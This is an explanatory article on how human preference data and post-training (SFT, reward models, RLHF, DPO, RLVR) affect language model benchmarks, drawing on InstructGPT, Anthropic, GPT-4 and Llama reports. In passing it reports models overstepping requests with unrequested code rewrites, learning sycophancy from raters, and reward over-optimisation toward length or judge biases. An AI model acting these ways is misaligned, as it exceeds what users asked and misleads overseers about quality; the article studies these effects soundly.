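# Human preference data and capability benchmark gains in language model post-training

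## Preference data, benchmarks and the stages of post-training

Developers first train a large language model on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) to assign a probability to each token that might come next. The result, called a base model, continues text and does little else. The RLHF Book, a textbook by Nathan Lambert, illustrates this with Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model gives the right name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made from the same base model, answers in two sentences.

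Post-training is all the training that turns the first kind of model into the second. Part of it relies on preference data, meaning records of which of two or more answers to the same prompt a person judged better. The people who make these judgements, whether paid or ordinary users, are called raters. After training on their choices, a model usually produces answers that raters like more. Developers use different measures for how much raters like the answers, how capable the model is, and how useful it is to people who bring their own work to it, and the results do not always agree.

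### What each stage learns from

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with example answers and train the model to imitate the answers. The training loss is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to each token in the example. This teaches the model the question-and-answer format and some basic skills, but the examples don't show it what to avoid.

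Preference training compares whole answers, so the model learns from the rejected answer as well as the chosen one. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* gives two reasons for collecting comparisons. The first is that people find it much easier to judge an answer than to write a better one. The second is that many requests, such as those for a poem, a kind tone or a clear explanation, have no right answer to imitate or check against.

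When a problem has a right answer, developers can use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts the problem many times, a program checks the final number or runs tests, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, calls this reward exact and the reward in preference training a learned proxy. RLVR's weakness is that it trains only on tasks a program can check, so the skill has to carry over to other tasks.

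The RLHF Book says that SFT mostly teaches format; preference training mostly changes style, with a smaller gain in capabilities; and RLVR improves performance on checkable problems. This is a practitioner's generalisation, and outsiders cannot easily test it because training recipes have become so mixed. In 2022, OpenAI built the assistant InstructGPT from GPT-3 by applying SFT, training a model to predict raters' choices, and then using reinforcement learning against those predictions. Tülu 3 in 2024 used about a million SFT examples, about a million preference pairs and RLVR on about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek R1 in 2025 relied mainly on large-scale RLVR and added preference rewards near the end.

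Lambert (2026) writes in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* that by 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models and distilling them into one. He also shows a chart from the research firm SemiAnalysis that puts post-training and reinforcement learning at 55% of the combined computing of Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026, up from 5% in early 2024. The later quarters are estimates, and the chart does not separate preference training from the rest. A higher benchmark score for a new model is therefore not evidence about preference data unless the developer also publishes scores for each stage of training.

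### From comparisons to a score

Reinforcement learning needs a number to raise, and a rater supplies only a choice. Most developers bridge the gap with a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every answer a hidden score $r$ and assumes that the chance of a rater choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

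The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. If A scores 1 point higher than B, the probability is $1/(1+e^{-1}) = 1/1.368$, or about 73%, so raters should pick A in roughly 73 of 100 comparisons. A gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the probability, so a reward of 4 is only good or bad relative to the reward for another answer to the same prompt.

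Nobody observes the hidden scores. Developers estimate them with a reward model, usually a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. They train it to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer the rater chose (the winner), $y_l$ is the one the rater rejected (the loser), $D$ is the collection of comparisons, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over them, and $\phi$ is the reward model's parameters. The loss on a pair is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen answer 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores the chosen answer 1 point lower.

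In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The objective has two parts:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

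Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, writes answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same probability under a frozen reference model, normally the SFT model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over answers written by the model in training. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities move apart. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily this difference is penalized. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that has become twenty times as likely as it was under the reference model loses $0.1 \times \ln 20$, about 0.3, from its reward.

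The penalty is used because a reward model is reliable only on answers similar to the rated ones it was trained on. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the language model close to such answers and stops it from collapsing into a few high-scoring ones. Without the penalty, training can drift towards high-scoring text that no rater would choose, which is known as over-optimisation.

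The same paper introduced a shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), that removes the separate reward model. For any reward $r$, the best solution to the objective above has a known form, which one can solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$\pi^*$ is the best model and $Z(x)$ a sum over every possible answer, which is far too expensive to compute. But $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. It is therefore the same for both answers in a pair, and since the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, it cancels. Let $q_\theta(x,y)$ be the ratio $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$, which is how many times as likely the answer is under the model in training as under the reference model. Putting the model in training in place of $\pi^*$ then gives the DPO loss:

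$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\log q_\theta(x,y_w) - \log q_\theta(x,y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

This is the reward-model loss, with the reward replaced by how much more likely the answer is under the model being trained than under the reference model. Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and makes the largest updates on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters and found it at least as good as reinforcement learning on summaries and single-turn dialogue.

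None of these formulas contains a term for whether an answer is true. Correctness raises the reward only to the extent that raters choose correct answers more often than incorrect ones. Lambert points out that tone, format, length, the rater's culture and the design of the rating screen also affect the single score. He therefore calls reward-model accuracy, which is how often the reward model agrees with raters, "a proxy for a proxy".

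### Four measurements

An automatically checked benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that a program scores. For example, SWE-bench Verified has 500 Python coding tasks, and a model solves one when its code change passes the task's tests. The score does not depend on anyone's preferences, but it also does not measure anything the tests leave out.

Many tasks have no such program, so benchmark designers write a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain or avoid, and a person or another language model grades against it. A rubric can require particular facts, which makes it stricter than asking which answer someone likes, but the grade still depends on the grader. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) tested language models as judges of factual answers that came with their reasoning attached. Almost all the judges accepted fewer answers when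 the reasoning was interrupted by stray but true statements. Smooth reasoning had evidently been leading judges to accept wrong answers, and weaker judges were easier to mislead.

A preference win rate is the share of comparisons in which one model's answer beats another's. It can be measured for any request, including one for a poem, but it depends on the opponent. A 73% win rate against a weak model may be less impressive than 50% against a strong one. Preference training uses the same kind of judgement as its signal, so a higher win rate afterwards mainly shows that the training achieved its aim. InstructGPT won most of its comparisons with GPT-3 but did worse on some public tests. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) call this loss an alignment tax in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

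Outcomes for users are the hardest to collect, because measuring whether people finish their own tasks sooner or better with the model takes a trial with real tasks. Expert review comes closer to measuring these outcomes than a test suite does. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, cite a study in which software maintainers would have declined to merge roughly half of the patches that passed SWE-bench's tests. But the maintainers in such a study are still judging an answer, and nobody has to work with the code afterwards.

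Automatic checks and win rates can disagree because the checking program has the correct result to compare against, while a rater has to work out whether an answer is correct. The answer's style can make this harder. In an experiment reported in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), researchers instructed models to write more or less assertively and asked crowdworkers to mark the errors. The crowdworkers trusted assertive answers more and missed more of the factual errors in them.

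Developers can narrow this gap by asking raters to check facts. The rating guide in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) tells raters to search the internet when they are unsure of a fact and to count misleading or incomplete answers as less correct. How closely preference matches correctness thus depends partly on how much checking a developer asks and pays for. Checking facts cannot prevent every rating error, however. Ouyang and colleagues note that their raters could misread what the user wanted because they had not written the prompts.

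### One bug, four answers

Correctness is only part of what a user needs from an answer. Suppose someone asks a coding assistant: "The monthly sales report leaves out the last day of the month. Please fix it." The cause is a loop that stops one day early. While reading the code, the assistant also finds that the program saves each month's total and that another script uses the saved totals for invoices. It might answer in any of these ways:

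1. It corrects the one faulty line and writes two sentences: the loop stopped a day early, and the totals saved for past months are still wrong, so recalculate them before sending invoices.
2. It makes the same correction and gives the same warning, spread over 400 words that restate the request, explain how loops work and end with a summary.
3. It makes the same correction and writes "Fixed."
4. It corrects the line and gives the warning briefly, but it also renames variables, adds input checks to three other functions and replaces the date library.

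All four answers pass a test that counts the days in the report, so they are equal in capability, which is the ability to do the task correctly. The 400-word answer lacks brevity, which means using no more words than the task needs. The answer "Fixed." lacks completeness, which means including everything the user needs, such as any problems met along the way. The answer with the new date library lacks restraint, which means doing no more than the user asked, whether in content, changes or actions. Its message is short, which shows that an answer can be brief and still lack restraint.

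A rater would spot the padding at once, but the missing warning is harder to notice. If neither answer in a pair mentions the saved totals, a rater who has not read the code cannot tell that anything is missing, and the user finds out when a customer disputes an invoice.

Models make similar unrequested rewrites in practice. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 working Python functions, so they knew the smallest repair in advance. For one function, a one-line fix passes all five tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, and its version passes the same tests. GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting repaired 82% of the 400 functions on the first attempt, but its excess editing (the share of code tokens changed beyond the smallest repair) was more than four times that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

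Adding an instruction to keep as much of the original code as possible cut average excess editing across 50 model settings from 0.195 to 0.131 and raised the share of successful repairs by 2.3 percentage points. Training can also reduce excess editing, but SFT overfitted to the kinds of bug in its examples, while reinforcement learning carried over better to new kinds. People can recognise smaller edits when they have the original code beside the repair. Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of working repairs, and in about 95% of the decided cases they found the repair with less excess editing easier to review.

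Tests that plant bugs in short functions probably make models look worse than they are on larger jobs. Goel and colleagues, at Microsoft, examined 7,660 successful patches by coding agents running 18 different models. They undid each block of changes in turn and counted it as needed if the task's tests then failed. On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer had. But 61% of the extra edits were tests and 13% were documentation, which reviewers may welcome even though nobody asked for them. On average, 89% of the blocks of actual code were needed to pass the tests, compared with 86% in the developers' own patches. A stricter check that also compared the program's behaviour reversed that small lead, so the result shows only that the models were about as restrained as developers. Of the unneeded blocks that the researchers probed, 89% changed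 what the program did.

On SWE-bench Verified, the number of tasks a model solved was almost unrelated to how much of its code was needed (a rank correlation of −0.10). On DeepSWE, a set of longer programming tasks, models that solved more tasks tended to leave in more unneeded code (a correlation of −0.59). The DeepSWE figure is based on only 17 models and uses each task's own tests to determine which code was needed.

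## InstructGPT: preferred answers and lower scores on some tests

InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in March 2022, was the first large test of how training on human preferences changes a general-purpose language model. Ouyang and colleagues trained three sizes of GPT-3 (1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters) on raters' judgements about many kinds of request. They then measured how much raters liked the answers and how the models scored on public tests.

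### The raters and the training

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Candidates took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate prompts. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own judgements on the first two parts. Of the 19 contractors who later answered a survey, three-quarters were under 35, and the largest national groups were Filipinos and Bangladeshis, at 22% each.

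Most of the prompts used for ranking came from people trying out earlier versions of the model on OpenAI's website. About 57% asked for open-ended writing or ideas, and only about 18% for classification or answers to questions. For each prompt, a rater scored four to nine answers on a scale of 1 to 7 and then ranked them. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairs to compare. These pairs overlap heavily, and when the researchers shuffled them all into one pool, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. They got better results by processing all the pairs from a prompt together.

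Raters agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. Agreement was 77% in a second group that had supplied no training data and taken no screening test. The reward model predicted the choices of raters whose data it was trained on 72% of the time and those of other raters 70% of the time, which is close to the rate at which raters agreed with each other. To save money, OpenAI had only one person judge most comparisons, so the data rarely shows where a second person would have disagreed. The instructions also changed during the project. Raters prioritized helpfulness when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness when judging the finished models.

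SFT used about 13,000 prompts with example answers. The 6-billion-parameter reward model learned from rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts. Reinforcement learning then ran on 31,000 prompts without human labels, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), which keeps each update small. For the largest model, this last step took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

### A small model beats a large one

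Raters preferred the 175B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They also preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. A second group of raters, who had not helped train the model, favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate, so it had not simply learned the preferences of the raters who had.

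The small model got 56% right on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending for a short description, while the large GPT-3 got 79%. People preferred the small model's answers because it did what they asked, not because it knew more. In one example, the researchers asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with three more story assignments, while the 175B InstructGPT started telling the story.

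Some of the improvement was in accuracy. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Preference training may also have taught it to hedge. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed several possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspect it hedged because they had told raters to reward humility about what one knows.

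In the reverse experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the 175B GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two collections of public language tasks, FLAN and T0. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model in 78% of comparisons and to the T0 model in 79%. Training on benchmark-like tasks had not produced the answers people liked, probably because customers mostly wanted writing and ideas.

### The losses, and what mixing in old text recovered

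The table gives scores for the 175B models when the prompt included worked examples. SQuAD 2.0 and DROP consist of questions about passages, and DROP often requires some counting or arithmetic. Their F1 score measures how closely the words of an answer match the expected ones, and BLEU does something similar for translations. The task in RTE is to determine whether a passage supports a conclusion.

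| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| RTE (% correct) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

With plain PPO, scores fell by about 18 points on SQuAD and 13 on translation, but rose by 10 on RTE. Some losses began before preference training. HellaSwag had already fallen in the SFT model, and so had DROP with no examples in the prompt, which dropped from 27.5 to 15.8 and then to 13.1 under PPO. The difference between the SFT and PPO scores doesn't isolate the effect of PPO, because PPO started from a slightly different SFT model, which had trained for fewer passes and on some of GPT-3's original training text.

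PPO-ptx was OpenAI's remedy, and it is the version that the name InstructGPT usually refers to, including in the win rates above. It adds a third term to the RLHF objective, after the reward and the KL penalty:

$$+\; \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

Here $z$ is a passage from GPT-3's original training text, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. The model thus keeps training to predict ordinary text during reinforcement learning. OpenAI used eight such passages for every answer the model generated in training.

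Mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning brought the SQuAD score back level with GPT-3's and raised the HellaSwag score above it, while raters liked the answers about as much as before. Scores on DROP and translation stayed lower. Without worked examples in the prompt, SQuAD also remained behind (59.9 against 64.3), and DROP recovered only to 15.2. Ouyang and colleagues warn that the pretraining text could also bring back unwanted behaviour. The gains also depended on when training stopped. After twice as much reinforcement learning, the 1.3B model's scores on DROP and SQuAD fell slightly below GPT-3's.

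The researchers tested a simpler fix, a stronger KL penalty, by raising its coefficient, $\beta$, to 100 times the normal value on the 1.3B model. The losses on DROP and SQuAD remained, and the reward fell sharply. The losses probably remained because the penalty applies only to answers the model writes to customers' prompts. It does not directly limit how the model changes on other kinds of text, such as a reading test.

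### Two results that pointed elsewhere

A month after OpenAI's paper, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) that the effect depended on model size. They trained seven models, ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. Their choices matched those of Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, and the crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work.

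After RLHF, the small models lost points on tests of common sense, trivia and school subjects. The 13B and 52B models gained on these tests, except for trivia, when the prompt had no worked examples, and stayed level when it did. Programming followed the same pattern, even though the preference data contained hardly any code. The larger models wrote more Python functions that passed their tests, presumably because they followed instructions better.

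Model size cannot fully explain the difference between the two teams' results, because OpenAI's 175B model was larger than any of Anthropic's and still lost points. The teams also used mostly different tests, and Anthropic's main set did not include SQuAD, DROP or translation. On HellaSwag, one of the capability tests they shared, scores rose for Anthropic's large models and fell for OpenAI's plain PPO model, but most of OpenAI's fall was already present after SFT, a stage that Anthropic skipped. Anthropic's results for small models are also harder to interpret, because the replies that crowdworkers compared came almost entirely from 52B models, so the small models were learning from judgements about text unlike their own.

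A year later, OpenAI found that GPT-4's average exam score was almost the same before and after RLHF. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the base model averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, and the model after RLHF averaged 74.0%. Scores on individual exams changed much more. They rose from 51.7% to 63.3% on a chemistry olympiad paper and from 57.5% to 67.5% on the quantitative part of the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants, but fell from 90.9% to 84.1% on SAT writing. Some of these exams are short, so a few questions can shift a score by several points.

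OpenAI left out the written-answer questions because its method of collecting answers probably favoured a model that follows instructions. This makes the comparison fairer but removes the questions on which RLHF would have helped most. The near-equal averages are good evidence that GPT-4 kept its knowledge after RLHF, but they reveal little about how well it could use that knowledge in an essay.

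### Why a score can move when knowledge does not

One reason for the lower scores is the format of the answers. OpenAI's tests cut off each written answer at the first line break and compared the rest with a short target. In a DROP example, the question is which age group had the second most people, and the target is "25 to 44". The reply "People aged 25 to 44 came second" is correct, but only three of its seven words match, so its F1 score is 0.6. A model that put a polite introduction on the first line and the answer on the second would score zero. If raters prefer full sentences, preference training encourages them, which can lower a score without weakening the skill being tested. OpenAI did not measure how much of the drop came from answer format.

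Bai and colleagues had the same kind of problem when they measured gender bias by having models complete "The CEO was a". Their RLHF models were less than a tenth as likely as the plain ones to use a gendered word, which left too little signal to measure. RLHF usually narrows the range of answers a model is likely to give, and that range may include none of the answers a rigid test allows.

Training can also change how confident a model is. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives an 80% probability are right about 80% of the time. The RLHF reward does not require these probabilities to stay accurate. Ouyang and colleagues found some evidence of a change in confidence using pairs of sentences that differ in the social group they suggest. They measured how evenly each 175B model divided its probability between the two sentences, on a scale where 1 is an even split. GPT-3 and PPO-ptx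 both scored 0.41, while plain PPO scored 0.33. Such a change would not affect a multiple-choice exam score if the same option remained the most probable, but it would affect a test that scores the probabilities themselves.

The lower scores may also reflect real forgetting, because training on conversations changes the same parameters that store other skills and can overwrite them. Larger models forget less, and Bai and colleagues think this helps explain why theirs kept their scores. The PPO-ptx results fit this account, because training on pretraining text restored many of the lost points. They also fit the format explanation, since pretraining text contains plenty of terse questions and answers. The 2022 experiments cannot separate the two explanations.

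### A different cost in newer models

All of these results come from models that developers have long since replaced. Training recipes have changed a lot, and the makers of open models such as Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 now publish scores for each training stage. Researchers have also proposed ways to reduce the alignment tax on common benchmarks. But Binz, Akata and colleagues (May 2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, reported lower scores after post-training on a different kind of test, which measures how well a model predicts what people do.

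The records cover psychology experiments with about 208,000 participants and 26 million responses. In one experiment, participants saw words such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and pressed a key to say whether each was a real English word. The model receives the instructions and the trials so far, and its score is the negative log-likelihood of the participant's next response, which is lower when the model gives that response a higher probability.

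If 60 of 100 people choose A and 40 choose B, a model that gives A a 60% probability has an average log loss of 0.67. A model that gives A 95% has a much worse loss of 1.23, even though both models give A the higher probability. Overconfidence alone could therefore make a model score worse. To check this, the researchers also counted how often each model's top choice matched the participant's. Post-trained models did worse on that measure too, so overconfidence was not the only cause.

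Across the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families, the base model predicted people better than its post-trained version in almost every comparison. The average difference was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. Both are small by the usual conventions, but the gap grew over successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04, 0.13 and then 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept improving.

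Binz and colleagues call this a form of alignment tax, but their test measures how well a model predicts what participants did, including their mistakes, rather than how capable it is. If most people fall for a trick question, a model that predicts the right answer gets a worse score. A lower score can therefore come from better reasoning, unlike a lower score on DROP, which usually means that a model answers fewer questions correctly. The loss matters mainly to those who want a model to stand in for people, for instance to simulate patients for trainee psychiatrists or to predict how the public will respond to a policy.

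The study also can't show how much of the loss comes from preference data, because it compares base models with models that had gone through several kinds of training. It does show that further training doesn't always cause this loss. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on responses from earlier psychology experiments, predicted people better than before fine-tuning (by 0.28 standard deviations), even on tasks outside its training data.

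## Llama 2 and Llama 3: collecting human comparisons at scale

About 40 contractors supplied the rankings for InstructGPT. For Llama 2-Chat, an assistant Meta released in July 2023, raters made more than a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. Meta's reports, *Llama 2* (2023) and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), are the fullest public account of how a large developer collects preference data and trains on it.

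Meta first paid people to write example answers for SFT. Its researchers compared 180 of these with answers from a model trained on such examples and found that the model's answers were often as good. They stopped at 27,540 examples and put more of the raters' effort into comparisons.

### From a prompt to a training pair

For Llama 2, raters wrote prompts, and two versions of the model answered each one. Meta also varied the temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are) to make the answers less alike. Raters had to choose one answer and grade it against the other as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure".

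Raters who write their own prompts know what they wanted, which avoids the misreadings that Ouyang and colleagues worried about. But they may favour answers that agree with them. Lambert raises this as an open question in *Preference Data*, inspired by John Schulman, a co-inventor of PPO. If raters do favour agreement, training on their choices teaches the model sycophancy, or agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy. Having one person write the prompts and another rate the answers would make long conversations impractical, because each new prompt depends on the previous answer.

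For Llama 3, Meta let raters improve the answer they had chosen, either by rewriting it or by telling the model what to fix. Some prompts therefore have three ranked answers: edited, chosen and rejected. Editing is most useful when both answers have the same fault, such as the missing warning in the earlier sales-report example. Choosing between two such answers cannot teach the model to give the warning, but a rater who notices that the warning is missing can add it.

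Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons for Llama 2 in weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 in the first week to 249,356 in the last. Almost half came in the last three weeks, because Meta had added raters and they had become faster. Meta asked for simple prompts at first and harder ones later. The average answer grew from 159 tokens to 259, but the prompts and the models had both changed, so this doesn't show that raters preferred longer answers.

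Llama 3 went through six rounds of collecting human comparisons and training. About 82% of the comparisons covered general requests in English, 7% covered code, 6% reasoning and tool use, and 5% other languages. Most comparisons therefore involved requests unlike the programming and mathematics problems in many capability benchmarks.

### Two reward models and a margin

A response can be helpful but unsafe, such as detailed instructions for making a bomb. Meta therefore collected helpfulness and safety comparisons under different instructions and trained a separate reward model on each, mixing in some data of the other kind. Both reward models started as copies of the chat model so that they would have the same knowledge. A reward model with less knowledge may fail to detect an invented fact and give the response a high score.

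To use the raters' grades, Meta added a margin $m$ to the usual reward-model loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l) - m\big)$$

In the large-margin version, $m$ is 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for the lowest grade. The small-margin version uses a third of these values. If the reward model scores the chosen answer 3 points above the rejected one, the loss without a margin is only 0.05, so training barely changes the scores. With a margin of 3, the loss is 0.69, and training keeps pushing the scores apart.

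The table shows how often the helpfulness reward model agreed with raters on comparisons that Meta had kept out of training.

| Rater's grade | No margin | Small margin | Large margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better/unsure | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

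The margin raised the reward model's accuracy by about half a point. Accuracy depended far more on how different the two answers were, and on near-ties the model did little better than chance. GPT-4, which had no training on Meta's data, agreed with the raters 58.6% of the time.

*HelpSteer2-Preference*, a later paper from NVIDIA, tested multiplying the ordinary loss by the grade, so that clear preferences counted for more without forcing a particular gap between the scores. On RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 pairs in which the better answer is known, this weighted loss scored 92.7%, while the ordinary loss and the margin loss both scored 91.5%.

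Meta's reward models became more accurate as weekly batches of human comparisons arrived, and were still improving when collection ended. The researchers concluded that, other things being equal, a more accurate reward model leads directly to a better chat model, but this holds only to the extent that raters pick the better response.

### From comparisons to a new model

Meta's main method for Llama 2 was rejection sampling. The model generates many answers to a prompt, the reward model selects the best one, and the developers fine-tune the model on that answer. Only the 70B model generated these answers, and Meta fine-tuned the smaller models on them too. Meta used rejection sampling alone up to the fourth version of Llama 2-Chat, then added PPO.

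PPO needs a single reward, so Meta combined the scores from its two reward models. It used the safety score when a prompt looked risky or when that score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers below the threshold were unsafe, but these made up only 55% of all unsafe answers.

For Llama 3, Meta used DPO instead of PPO. DPO needed less computing for large models and performed better, especially on IFEval, a benchmark of precise instructions such as starting every sentence with the letter g. Each round had four main steps:

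1. Meta trained a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far.
2. The latest chat model wrote between 10 and 30 answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best.
3. Meta used these answers for SFT, together with synthetic examples and a few written or edited by people.
4. It then ran DPO, mostly on the newest comparisons.

Meta discarded the pairs with the two lowest grades. This makes sense because near-ties are noisy, but it also removes mild preferences. For example, if raters usually find a shorter answer only "slightly better", their preference for shorter answers has little effect on the model.

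### Why each round needs new comparisons

Comparisons are on-policy when the answers come from the model in training or a closely related model. Meta's researchers warn that a reward model can quickly lose accuracy when the chat model starts to write answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. Suppose early answers often ignore half of the question, and the good ones tend to be long. The reward model learns to give long, complete answers high scores. Once every answer is complete, length may be the only rewarded feature that still differs between them, and further training then makes the answers longer.

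New comparisons also become less informative as the model improves. Over the 14 batches for Llama 2, raters graded more and more pairs as nearly equal, and a reward model learns least from such pairs. Harder prompts help because they bring back clear differences between the answers.

Meta trained the Llama 3 reward model on all its preference data but used mostly recent batches for DPO. This may be because old comparisons are probably less of a problem for a reward model, which can learn from any pair what makes one answer better. DPO directly changes the probability of the two answers in the pair, and the current model may never write answers like those.

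NVIDIA's results fit this explanation. NVIDIA trained Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on comparisons between other models' answers and tested it on Arena Hard, where a GPT-4 model compares answers to 500 difficult user prompts with those of an older GPT-4. The model scored 55.7 before this training, about 53 after DPO, and 85.0 after REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that trains on the model's own answers. After REINFORCE, however, its answers to another set of questions were also 27% longer, so part of the gain may come from a bias toward longer answers in the judge model. Lambert considers on-policy data important but says the need for it is poorly documented.

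Training only on the newest material can also make a model worse at some tasks. The third version of Llama 2-Chat was trained only on answers from the second and became worse at writing rhymes. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions and reports that this largely fixed the problem, though it gives no figures. OpenAI used a similar remedy for InstructGPT, mixing in text from pretraining.

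### What happened to benchmark scores

Meta tracked Llama 2-Chat's progress across versions mainly by its win rate against ChatGPT. By the third version, the model won more than half of the comparisons on both helpfulness and safety, as judged by Meta's own reward models. The final version won more than 60% with GPT-4 as the judge. Human raters saw a smaller difference. On about 4,000 other prompts, none of which involved programming or reasoning, they preferred the 70B model 36% of the time and rated 31.5% of the comparisons as ties, so it won about 53% of the decided comparisons.

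Meta reports scores only for the base models on capability benchmarks such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The 70B base model scored 68.9% on MMLU, but measuring the effect of preference training would also require the chat model's score.

Meta published before-and-after scores for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 50.2% for the Llama 2 70B base model to 64.1% for the chat model. SFT, safety training and RLHF all came between the two measurements, so the gain cannot be attributed to RLHF alone.

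The causes of benchmark gains are even harder to separate in Llama 3's six rounds. Meta adjusted the mix of training data in each round to improve scores on a wide range of benchmarks. It trained a separate programming model on a trillion tokens, mostly code, and used it to help produce training data. It also generated 2.7 million synthetic programming examples for SFT and tested about a million of them by running the code. Data filters affected scores too. When Meta kept only programming answers that an earlier Llama model had judged correct and well styled, benchmark scores fell because the filter had removed too many hard problems. Meta solved this by revising some of those hard examples until they passed the filter.

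Comparing scores before and after DPO would not isolate the effect of human judgements either, because the model had already learned from them during SFT, when a reward model trained on those judgements chose the answers. Isolating their effect would require repeating a whole round without the preference data.

### What the instructions decide

Raters apply the developer's rules as well as their own taste. NVIDIA's rating guide for *HelpSteer2-Preference* puts following instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. Completeness outranks brevity because the guide counts completeness as part of correctness, while needless length counts only against clarity. If two answers are otherwise tied, the rater should choose the shorter one.

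A rater could easily conclude from the guide's examples that longer answers are better. To illustrate "slightly better", the guide compares two correct explanations of photosynthesis. The longer one is rated higher for its style and formatting, and because it "gives additional facts about photosynthesis". This is consistent with the guide's rule against padding, which covers only irrelevant information.

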